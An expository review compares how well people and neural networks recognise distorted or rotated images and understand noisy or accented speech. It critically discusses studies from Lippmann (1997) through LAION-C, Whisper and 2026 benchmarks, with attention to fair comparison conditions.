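If people, too, are robust only because of enormous practice, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber and colleagues tested this with children aged 4 to 15. One group saw photographs with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white, another saw warped photographs, and a third saw pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

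Even the four- to six-year-olds recognised distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet. They made more mistakes than adults, but they also did so on clean pictures, where, for example, they recognised 36% of clocks and adults recognised 97%. Relative to their own clean scores, their accuracy fell about as much as adults' did under noise, and nearly as much under warping. Like adults, they relied mostly on shape, choosing it 88% of the time when they named either the shape or the texture in a mixed picture.

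Huber and colleagues then estimated how many "images" a child has seen by multiplying time awake by how often the eyes settle on a new point, which is about 2.6 times a second in young children and 3.4 in adults. The estimate for the 13- to 15-year-olds was 779 million. The network SWAG, whose accuracy on the distorted pictures was within two points of that age group's, had processed 7.2 billion pictures in training (3.6 billion, twice each).

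Counting every glance as a new image surely overstates the children's experience, since consecutive glances often show much the same scene. At one new image a minute, a five-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has seen about 1.3 million images, roughly as many as ImageNet contains. The count for networks is also debatable. If repeated showings of the same picture don't count, BiT-M learned from 14 million images, no more than a child of six or seven has seen by one of the moderate estimates.

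The study had only three adults per experiment. It also used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, to avoid frustrating the children. This selection favours people over networks, although the networks had an advantage too, because the photographs came from ImageNet. The comparison between children and adults is less affected, because both groups saw photographs selected the same way.

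These results weaken the objection that people do better only because they have had more practice. They don't show that human vision starts from nothing, since evolution shaped the visual system. Children also see continuous scenes that they can touch and hear, which may teach them more than separate photographs teach a network.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Native speakers of English occasionally say "I swimmed" although they know the correct form. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, yet they stare longer at an object that floats, as if surprised. A poor score can therefore result from the test conditions rather than missing knowledge.

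Firestone recommends evening out the conditions by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or choosing a suitable task for each. One group of researchers gave several networks a human limit by placing a model of the retina in front of them, then looked for attacks that would still fool them. To make the networks label a cat as a dog, the attack had to add dog-like features, and people who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog.

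Zhou and Firestone tested people under a limit that networks face, having to choose from a fixed set of labels. They showed people meaningless patterns that networks had given labels such as "crossword puzzle". Nobody would describe the patterns that way unprompted, but when people had to choose from the networks' labels, they agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance. Some strange answers therefore come partly from the lack of an option such as "none of these".

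Giving people and machines separate tasks can change which of them seems to fail abruptly. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer identify the object. At the last small reduction, the share of people who succeeded fell by 71 points on average, while the score of computer vision systems on the same crops fell by only 14. People therefore seemed to fail abruptly and machines gradually. But the crops marked the limit of human recognition, and the machines' limit could lie elsewhere. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network choosing the crops, the network's score fell by 99 points.

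The two large drops were measured somewhat differently. The human figure is an average over many people, while the network figure is the probability that a single network gave to the right label, which fell from 99.99% to 0.02% in one example. A single observer's answers switch abruptly, and averaging over many different networks would probably make the network's drop less steep. The experiment still undermines the original contrast, because it shows that how sharply recognition fell, for both people and the network, depended on whether the crops were chosen at the limit of what people could recognize or what the network could.

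A conclusion drawn from too few networks is unreliable even if people and networks were tested under the same conditions. As an example of a deep difference, Firestone cited networks that scored near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, but the networks in that study had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same family of 23 puzzles, using 28,000 examples for each, and got high accuracy on all of them.

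Funke and colleagues propose five checks, one of which is matching conditions. The others are to isolate the property under study from everything else that differs, to avoid assuming that a method that works is the only one possible, to test whether a conclusion holds in new settings, and to avoid inferring human reasoning from a machine's success. One of their experiments shows why conclusions need testing in new settings. A ResNet-50 distinguished closed outlines from open ones 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. When the lines changed colour, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, whereas people scored 91% with white lines instead of black.

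Performance is what matters to someone who relies on a network. If a car misreads a sign, the error affects its passengers even when the cause is the way the camera encodes fog. Competence matters more for explaining the failure and for judging whether a different camera or more training would fix it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a text task can also hide what a model is able to do.

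### Which people, and which pictures?

Whether a network is "better than people" can depend on whether it is compared with the average participant, the best participant or a trained expert. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues compare the best person with the best model on each distortion, because older models would have pulled the models' average down. This is a demanding standard for the models, since luck inflates the best person's score. Each person judged about 600 pictures. If these were spread evenly over the six distortions and five levels, each person saw about 20 pictures per combination, and someone whose true accuracy was 50% would often score 40% or 60% by chance.

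The best human standard depends on what the comparison is for. An average across people suits a claim about human vision in general, but a decision about replacing someone with a network should rest on a comparison with the person who does the job. Students would be close to guessing on the tumour images that Guan and Zhou used, so outperforming them would mean little, and the network should be compared with a pathologist.

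Critics of AI can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. People get tired over a long series of trials, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes, while algorithms do not. Comparing a network with an imagined person who never makes mistakes is therefore unfair.

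Xu and colleagues leave out pictures that nobody can recognise, because these are useless for finding out whether people and networks see alike. In the data they analysed, people were reliably above chance in 54 of 65 conditions. Leaving out the other 11 is sensible when comparing errors, but it could hide an advantage of the networks when comparing accuracy, because a picture that people cannot recognise may still contain information that a network can use.

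### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of pictures, speech or text deserves more trust if it meets these conditions:

- People and networks get the same inputs and the same choice of answers, and people have had some practice at the task.
- The study states how long people could look, listen or think. A time limit makes a human win more convincing and a network's win less so.
- Readers can tell whether the network's training data included the same kind of distortion, or the test items themselves.
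- Nobody chose the inputs because one side had already got them right or wrong.
- The number and expertise of the participants fit the claim.
- At least one side scores above chance, and the study reports both sides' accuracy on clean inputs.

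## Who recognises degraded and unusual images better?

In 2017, people were much better than neural networks at recognising objects in blurred and noisy photographs. The best networks have since matched or outperformed people on most of the artificial distortions that laboratories have tested on both. People are still much better than most networks at recognising objects and scenes from unusual viewpoints, though a few models come close.

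### Ten breeds of dog

In one of the first direct comparisons of people and deep networks, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 online workers to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The workers first looked through 25 photographs of each breed and could view them again during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory. Dodge and Karam blurred the test photographs or added noise, at five levels each. They set the highest noise level at twice the strength at which people in a pilot still recognised most of the dogs.

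In Dodge and Karam's study of dog pictures, human participants averaged 92.9% accuracy on clean images, and three networks pretrained on ImageNet did about as well. On distorted images the participants were far more accurate, even after the networks were trained further on blurred or noisy pictures. Blur lowered the participants' accuracy more than noise did, while the reverse was true for the networks.

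The further training was slight, since it used only 250 photographs. The procedure may also have helped people. Each picture first appeared at its strongest distortion, and anyone who named the breed correctly got credit for all the milder levels too. Otherwise, the picture came back later, one level clearer. Someone guessing at random each time would have had five attempts by the mildest level and would score 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, while an observer that gives the same answer every time would score 10%. At high distortion the original networks put most pictures into one or two breeds, so repeated attempts probably helped them less. Repeated attempts can't explain a human lead at the strongest level, where everyone had one attempt.

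### Twelve distortions

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues ran a much wider test, with twelve kinds of distortion, 82,880 trials and the sixteen-category procedure from the previous section. They compared people with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

| Human lead over the three networks | Distortions |
|---|---|
| Little or none | greyscale, false colours |
| Small | low contrast, equalised power spectrum, phase noise |
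| Large | uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation, three kinds of "eidolon" warping |

(High-pass filtering keeps mainly the fine detail. Equalising the power spectrum gives all pictures the same balance of coarse and fine detail, and phase noise scrambles where that detail lies.)

As the pictures got worse, the networks also began to favour a few categories. ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong uniform noise, while people kept spreading their answers over all sixteen categories. This resembles the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues later described. However, they predict that a network will fall back on the categories that were common in training, and "bottle" has far fewer ImageNet labels than "dog". Geirhos and colleagues also found that category frequency did not fully explain the networks' preferences.

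The participants had presumably seen blur and rain before, so familiarity might explain part of their lead. van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, chose a distortion that neither side was likely to have met, a whirl that twists the picture around its centre. They also covered some pictures with a strong red, green or blue tint. Sixty-five people and three networks learned to tell apart seven kinds of monkey, ape and lemur from 15 photographs each. Here are the results, with the median for people (guessing gives 14%):

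| | Natural | Mild whirl | Medium whirl | Strong whirl | Tint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 61.9% | 81.0% |
| AlexNet | 76.2% | 66.7% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 38.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.0% | 76.2% | 52.4% | 28.6% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 71.4% | 61.9% | 28.6% | 23.8% |

Accuracy fell for both people and networks as the whirl got stronger, but the networks lost more. From the natural pictures to the strongest whirl, people lost 24 percentage points and the networks lost between 43 and 52. The tint lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points and ResNet-50's by more than 50, although networks had performed well on greyscale and false-colour images in 2018. Each network figure is based on only 21 pictures, so a single picture changes it by nearly 5 points, and small differences between networks mean little. People could also take as long as they liked over each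 answer.

### What happens when networks train on the distortion?

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images, and the networks consistently did better than people on the kind of distortion they had trained on. They generalised extremely poorly to other kinds. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise. People see little difference between these two kinds of noise, and informal comparisons suggested that people find both about equally hard.

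A network may need different methods to handle the two kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels fully black or white and leaves the rest unchanged, so a network can learn to ignore the extreme pixels and use the others. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, so no clean pixels remain.

Dodge and Karam had already found that the benefits of further training on one kind of distortion do not easily carry over to another. They proposed a "gating" network that identifies the kind and strength of the distortion, then passes the image to a network trained for it. This design is reasonable for a factory camera with three known faults, but much less useful for a car that could encounter any kind of distortion.

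Any claim that networks beat people on noisy pictures therefore has to state what the networks trained on.

### New photographs of the same things

Pictures can change in ways other than artificial distortion. According to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), models trained on ImageNet lose 11–14% of their accuracy on ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set of ordinary photographs. This looks like a failure to cope with a very mild shift, which one would expect to give people no trouble.

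However, the same paper attributes a substantial part of the loss to the scoring. More of the new photographs show several things, and the test accepts only one answer. If a picture labeled "desk" also shows a computer, the answer "computer" is marked wrong, whether it comes from a network or a person. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites human evaluations of a subset of the original ImageNet in which 40–60% of the pictures also had more than one valid label. It describes a fairer comparison of people and models, in which a panel of five experts reviewed the answers of both on 1,000 images. The raw drop on ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that networks handle new photographs worse than people do.

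### The 2021 retest

In 2021, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of pictures in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, and collected 85,120 new trials from 90 people. Twelve of the sets reused the pictures from the 2018 twelve-distortion study, now cropped so that people and networks saw the same area. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures restyled as paintings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

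The most accurate models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including 11 of the 12 distortions from 2018. In that year, people had led on ten of the distortions and roughly tied with models on the other two. People were still more robust on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures whose shape and texture conflict. Most of these remove fine surface texture or make it misleading, which would hurt a network that relies on texture. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the painted pictures also have misleading textures, and models led on those.

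Averaged over all 17 sets, only two of the 52 models were more accurate than people. One was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to each other, and was trained on 14 million images. The other was Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million images and was ahead by a large margin. CLIP came just behind people. The 24 standard networks trained only on ImageNet (about 1.3 million images) all did worse.

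Geirhos and colleagues found that training on more pictures had the largest effect on robustness. Networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from pictures without labels, were unusually robust to noise and low contrast, but ordinary networks trained with the same random crops, colour changes and blur were just as robust. A ResNet-50 trained the way CLIP was did very badly, so CLIP's method was not enough by itself. The more strongly networks were trained to resist attacks, the more vulnerable they became to ordinary distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

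People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds in this test, and the paper acknowledges that they might do better with more time. It therefore claims that the best models exceed what people can do at a glance.

### LAION-C: distortions that the web does not contain

In 2025, Li and colleagues published LAION-C, designed for models that had already met blur and noise in web pictures. It has six highly artificial distortions, each at five levels:

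- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of a similar average colour.
- Glitched slides rectangular regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short strokes, each in the average colour of its area.
- Geometric shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures over the picture.
- Stickers scatters 100 to 1,200 small squares cut from other photographs.
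- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid.

The best evidence that these images are unfamiliar is their Fréchet distance from LAION (about 70, against 40 for ImageNet-C). Li and colleagues calculated it from a CLIP model's features, so it reflects how different the images are as represented by the kind of model being tested. They also point out that models do much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same sixteen categories. This is weaker evidence, because an image can be hard for anyone to recognise without being unfamiliar, for example if stickers hide the whole dog.

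Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 students, who each judged 600 pictures (11,400 in all). The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. For each distortion, the "best model" is the highest scorer among the 18 models with published figures. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which one model was trained on the distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Model trained on the distortions |
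|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 89.8% |

The best person and the best model score close to each other on the first three distortions. Each student saw one distortion for five blocks of 60 pictures and another for the next five, so only about six people saw any given distortion. Chance alone would typically move a score based on 300 pictures by about 3 points, enough to explain much of the difference on these three distortions. It can't explain the best model's leads of 18 to 41 points on the other three.

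Comparing only the best scores hides how uneven the models are. The "best model" scores in the table come from three different networks. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall average, at 67.5%, against 47.0% for the average student. Yet it did slightly worse than the average student on mosaic (48.8%) and about the same on glitched pictures (70.8%). The best human score overall, 55.2%, is the average of the six best scores, so it probably doesn't belong to any one person. A ResNet-50 with a respectable 81.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored only 19.9% here. The general-purpose 2024 models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2%, a little above the average student.

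The vertical lines are the most interesting case for graceful degradation. Averaged over all levels, the best model is 3 points ahead of the best person, but at the strongest level people beat every model. The best model must have been ahead at some milder level, and its performance must then have fallen further than people's as the lines got stronger. An average over levels, or a test that left out the strongest level, would not have shown this reversal.

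### How did the models win, and how much was left to see?

Li and colleagues estimate that the stickers and shapes hide 62–66% of the object at the mildest level and 92–93% at the strongest. Even at the strongest level, some of the background shows between the stickers, and the researchers think the models were probably using it. A patch of water, for example, suggests a boat even when no boat is visible.

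This is a legitimate way to get the right label, and finding such faint clues takes skill, but it is not quite the ability the test was meant to measure. A network that infers boats from water may well miss a boat on a trailer. The models' advantage on the luminance checkerboard is harder to dismiss, because that distortion leaves the object in place and changes only its brightness. Li and colleagues suggest that models that process a picture patch by patch can draw information from the light and dark cells separately.

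The last column of the table shows how much information the distortions leave in the pictures. Li and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer on over 336,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet's training set. Its accuracy on pictures distorted with vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and from 19.4% to 90.0% at the strongest level of distortion. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell by less than one percentage point. Only the hardest mosaic and sticker pictures may have remained too difficult for it.

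Earlier sections used people's success to show that a blurred picture still contains enough information to identify the dog. Here, a trained network recovered far more from the distorted pictures than any student did, so people's accuracy doesn't show the limit of what can be recovered from a picture. Two observers can both miss most of the information in it. Li and colleagues don't recommend training on distortions as a way to make networks robust. As in 2018, such training only makes that distortion familiar to the network.

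LAION-C is good evidence that the best vision models now recognise strangely distorted images about as well as people do, and in some cases much better. Its overall average is weaker evidence because it depends on which distortions were chosen. Two of the six cover up the object, and a different six could easily have favoured people.

### Objects in unusual poses

Turning an object can hide its usual outline and show a side that few photographs include. Networks had long performed poorly on such images. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* measured an average drop in accuracy of 29.5% from upright to unusual poses, and changing the object's size as well lowered every network's accuracy further.

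Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, added people to the comparison. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, such as violins and lawnmowers, upright and at odd angles against an empty background. The empty background removed the sort of clue that may have helped the models on LAION-C. Observers chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

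| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

People given unlimited time were just as accurate when the objects were rotated. The five vision networks lost a third of their accuracy, falling to 67%. This is worse than it looks because guessing gives 50%, so a network could score 67% by recognising only a third of the rotated objects and guessing the rest.

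The choice of pictures made the test harder for networks. Ollikka and colleagues showed 180 random rotations of each object to a version of EfficientNet, the same Noisy Student model that had outperformed people in 2021. For each object they chose one pose that it recognised and, if they could find one, a pose that it got wrong. The wrong answer option also came from this network. If it had labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, the choice was between "stretcher" and "matchstick". Networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the other networks were likely to get the same pictures wrong.

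Ollikka and colleagues therefore report the two groups separately. On poses that EfficientNet had recognised, the five networks averaged 80.0%, and on those it had got wrong, 54.2%. People were close to perfect on both. Because EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses but on 47% of the rotated pictures in the test, we can estimate what an unselected set would have given:

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%

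On that estimate, the selection widened the gap between people and the networks from about 23 points to 32, so it doesn't explain most of the gap.

People recognised rotated objects much better when they had more time. When they saw an image for 40 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise that interrupts further processing, they did no better than SWAG. With 150 milliseconds, they recovered much of the lost accuracy. Without a limit, they took 2 seconds on average. The brain may use the extra time to gather more evidence, to pass signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, or to move the eyes over the object. Eye movements can't explain the improvement at 150 milliseconds, because they take longer than that to help.

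In the 2021 retest, models also outperformed people on rotated pictures, but the rotations were limited to turning the whole picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and people had only 200 milliseconds. These results suggest that part of the models' lead may have come from the time limit.

It is harder to explain why Gemini, a general-purpose model from 2024, matched people on a test that specialised vision networks failed. One possible reason is that a person or a chat model can look at the picture again with the two options in mind, whereas an ordinary vision network scores all its categories without being given the two options. But GPT-4o and Claude could do this too and did much worse, so it can't be the whole reason.

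### Where people and current models lead

No published comparison from 2026 seems to have tested today's strongest multimodal models and people on naming the objects in the same degraded photographs. Xu and colleagues reused 14 of the older distortion sets that year, but their 31 models were image classifiers and early vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP. Recent tests of larger models use related tasks, and the results depend heavily on the task.

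Ordinary blur and noise no longer seem to reduce the accuracy of multimodal models much. In *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025), these models had to match faces and words across altered pictures. Blur and noise caused negligible losses and occasionally improved accuracy, but changes that resemble visual illusions reduced it far more. Larger models were not always more robust; the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma was more brittle than the 4-billion one. Human annotators scored above 95%.

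Models come close to people at identifying the type of distortion in an image. In *DistortBench* (2026), people and models chose which of four distortions had damaged a picture. The average person scored 60.2% and the best of 18 models scored 61.9%. A majority vote among people reached 65.7%, but that figure is based on only 233 pictures and could easily be several points off. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested whether models group marks and objects the way human vision does. Some proprietary models were both highly accurate and closely aligned with people, but many were not.

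Viewpoint remains difficult for many models. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open-source models could usually tell whether an object had turned, averaging 84.2%. When they had to judge how far it had turned, they averaged 37.1% and 39.2% on two tasks, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. People scored 93.3% and 88.9% on the same two tasks. Proprietary models did better than the open-source ones but followed the same pattern.

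*4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether observers could recognise a scene after the viewpoint had moved by at least 45 degrees. Guessing gives 25%. A human observer scored 82%. Qwen3-VL-235B, a very large open model, scored 19%, although it recognised 90% of the scenes from an unchanged viewpoint. None of the 14 open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 235 billion weights, scored above 31%. GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every scene from an unchanged viewpoint, but its accuracy after a change of viewpoint ranged from 15% to 75% and was higher for larger scenes.

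In that test, accuracy pooled over sixteen models was lowest, at 15%, when the viewpoint had moved 135 degrees, and recovered to 23% at 180 degrees. Accuracy clearly below chance means that something in the new view was misleading the models. Blur instead removes information, which pushes accuracy towards chance but not below it.

The weakness does not seem to be inherent in neural networks. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested whether people and models could find the object whose shape didn't match the others, across different viewpoints. VGGT, a network trained on several views of the same scene, scored 83.0% on a normalised scale and people scored 78.9%, which was not a significant difference. The network that VGGT uses to process each picture scored only 28.5% by itself. The gain came from learning from multiple views, rather than from better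 processing of single pictures.

The largest human lead comes from pictures with no degradation. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems that require looking around a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models in July 2026, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Without the pictures, GPT-5.5 still solved 2 of the 85, only seven fewer than with them. A model that accurately names objects in damaged photographs may therefore still be unable to search a clear one.

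## Who understands noisy and accented speech better?

In the 1990s, speech recognition software often made ten times as many errors as people, and noise widened the gap. The best recent systems match or beat ordinary listeners on English in several kinds of noise. They do worse in other languages and in echoing rooms, and some occasionally ruin a whole transcript by repeating or inventing words.

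### Word errors, decibels and thresholds

The usual score for a transcript is its word error rate. Suppose a speaker says "Nina wants seven heavy tables" and the transcript reads "Nina wants eleven tables now". One word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra, which makes three errors against five spoken words, or 60%. In general,

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

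The word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Some studies instead report word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate, so it can be negative.

The sentence about Nina comes from the matrix test, a hearing test that exists in more than 20 languages. *Interactive spatial speech recognition maps based on simulated speech recognition experiments* (2021) explains that the test builds every sentence from the same 50 common words in a fixed order. A listener who hears "Nina wants seven" can't guess whether the tables are heavy or large, so the test mostly measures hearing rather than skill at guessing.

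The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB they are equal. At 10 dB the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at −10 dB it is one tenth as powerful.

The speech reception threshold is the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener recognises half the words. It is the speech equivalent of the threshold on a psychometric curve. A lower threshold means the listener can cope with more noise. Hearing specialists use the threshold in diagnosis, so researchers can compare a machine with a person who has a known degree of hearing loss.

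### A tenfold gap in 1997

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected the best published results for people and machines on six sets of recordings. In one study, 12 listeners transcribed newspaper sentences mixed with the noise of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour. They got about 1% of the words wrong even at 10 dB, the noisiest level. The best machine got 12.8% wrong after adapting to a sample of the noise. Without adaptation, machine error rates exceeded 40%.

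Changing the microphone had a similar effect. When a cheap microphone replaced a good one close to the speaker's mouth, the machine error rate rose from 6.6% to about 24%. The human error rate rose from about 0.4% to 0.8%, though the human figures come from a majority vote among three listeners, which removes many slips of attention. On telephone conversations, machines got 43% of words wrong and human transcribers got 4% wrong.

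On spoken digits, the speech recognizers' error rate was about 2% in quiet. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, it rose to almost 100% without noise adaptation and 40% with the best adaptation, while two human listeners stayed below 1%.

Most of these machines used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that deep networks later replaced. The results show how far early speech recognition lagged behind people, but they are not evidence about deep networks.

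### Deep Speech 2 and Lohn's comparison

For speech, Lohn relied on published results for Deep Speech 2, a deep network from the Chinese company Baidu. Its training set contained 11,940 hours of English. These are the word error rates that Lohn used:

| Test recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Read news, 1992 set | 3.10% | 5.03% |
| Read news, 1993 set | 4.42% | 8.08% |
| Audiobooks, clean set | 5.15% | 5.83% |
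| Audiobooks, harder set | 12.73% | 12.69% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% |
| British, Irish and other Commonwealth accents | 14.85% | 8.15% |
| Accents from continental Europe | 18.44% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

Lohn concluded that people are more robust, but that the network's decline is gradual and "comparable in magnitude" to theirs. From the 1992 news set to real noise, the network's error rate rose by 18.5 percentage points, 2.7 times the human increase of 6.8. The network made fewer errors than people on the news set but nearly twice as many in real noise.

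Those two rows use different recordings, so some of the change may have nothing to do with noise. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) includes a better control, in which the same speakers read the same sentences without noise. On these recordings, the network and people had almost the same error rate, at 3.34% and 3.46%. Real noise added 18.5 percentage points to the network's error rate and 8.4 to people's, while simulated noise added 41.7 and 27.9. The network's error rate therefore rose about 2.2 times as much as people's in real noise and 1.5 times as much in simulated noise. The paper's figures for the network differ slightly from Lohn's.

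The comparison is closer for accents. The network's error rate was 15.0 points higher on Indian accents than on American or Canadian ones, and the human rate was 17.3 points higher. Most of the human transcribers lived in the United States, which may be why they found Indian accents so hard. Transcribers in Delhi might well have made fewer errors on Indian accents than on American or Canadian ones.

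"Comparable in magnitude" is therefore fair for Indian accents but overstates the similarity for noise. These figures don't support the word "gradual", because the test sets don't form a scale of severity.

Lohn also warned that the accents and noise may have been in the training data. Deep Speech 2's developers had added noise to 40% of the training clips, and they attributed some of its improvement on accents to training on more accented speech. An earlier, shallower network from the same team had an error rate of 6.3% without noise and 67.9% in real noise. The moderate decline of Deep Speech 2 is therefore a result of how it was built and trained, rather than a general property of neural networks.

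The human scores are also biased. Two paid workers transcribed each clip, which lasted about 5 seconds. They could replay it as often as they liked and spent an average of 27 seconds on it. Only the better of their two transcripts counted. Two people's transcripts probably differ most on difficult clips, so a single person's performance may have declined more steeply with noise than the table suggests.

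More training data reduced errors on noisy and ordinary speech by about the same proportion. When the developers increased the data a hundredfold, to 12,000 hours, the error rate fell from 29.2% to 8.5% on ordinary recordings and from 51.0% to 13.6% on noisy ones. The error rate on noisy speech was still about 1.6 times the rate on ordinary speech, down from 1.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern for images, where better overall accuracy accounted for most of the apparent gain in robustness.

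### People without practice

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford, Kim and colleagues argue that such tests measure different abilities in networks and people. A network has usually trained on many hours of recordings from the same collection as the test clips, so its score measures in-distribution performance. The people who transcribe the clips usually haven't practiced on that collection, so their score measures out-of-distribution performance. Networks trained on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection in the table above, could match a person on it and still make about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings.

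Radford and colleagues trained a model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and tested it on standard collections it had not been trained on. They compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a network adapted to LibriSpeech. Both models got 2.7% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test. On 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 got an average of 29.3% of words wrong, compared with 12.8% for Whisper.

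Whisper was about as robust across speech collections as the one person in the comparison. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, professional transcribers' error rate was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. Many networks trained mainly on LibriSpeech did better than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them did worse in pub noise when the signal-to-noise ratio was below 10 dB.

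### Listening tests since 2024

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) tested native British listeners, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The speakers were recorded with and without a cotton face mask, and the recordings had either pub noise or a steady hiss with the same balance of pitches as speech. According to the University of Zurich's account, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the newest model, Whisper large-v3, did significantly better than people in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. People did better than the other systems.

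Accents do not seem to remove this advantage. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) tested four recognisers on noisy English speech from non-native speakers, and Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners.

Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, reached a result less favourable to speech recognition models, using material from hearing tests. On unpredictable sentences in American English, the largest Whisper model had a speech reception threshold similar to that of a person with mild hearing loss. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German, so it could tolerate only about a third as much noise power. For German speech in echoing rooms, the gap between Whisper and people was at least 5.9 dB.

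If the 4.9 dB penalty for German also applies in echoing rooms, about 1 dB of that gap would remain for English, though this is a rough subtraction and the actual gap could be larger. Hoffner and colleagues also estimate, from the difference between the languages, that Whisper could do better than people with normal hearing on American English without echoes. That is hard to reconcile with their measurement in English, where Whisper performed like listeners with mild hearing loss, and the measurement deserves more weight. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* reports a similar range for modern recognisers, from normal hearing to mild impairment.

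*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports the clearest advantage for machines. Twenty listeners transcribed noisy recordings of largely unrelated English sentences, which they could pause and replay, at signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and 10 dB. The researchers also tested programs that remove noise from recordings. The last column shows word accuracy after one of these programs, SGMSE+, had processed the noisy audio.

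| | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, then processed by SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 69.0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 73.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 68.5% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 59.7% |

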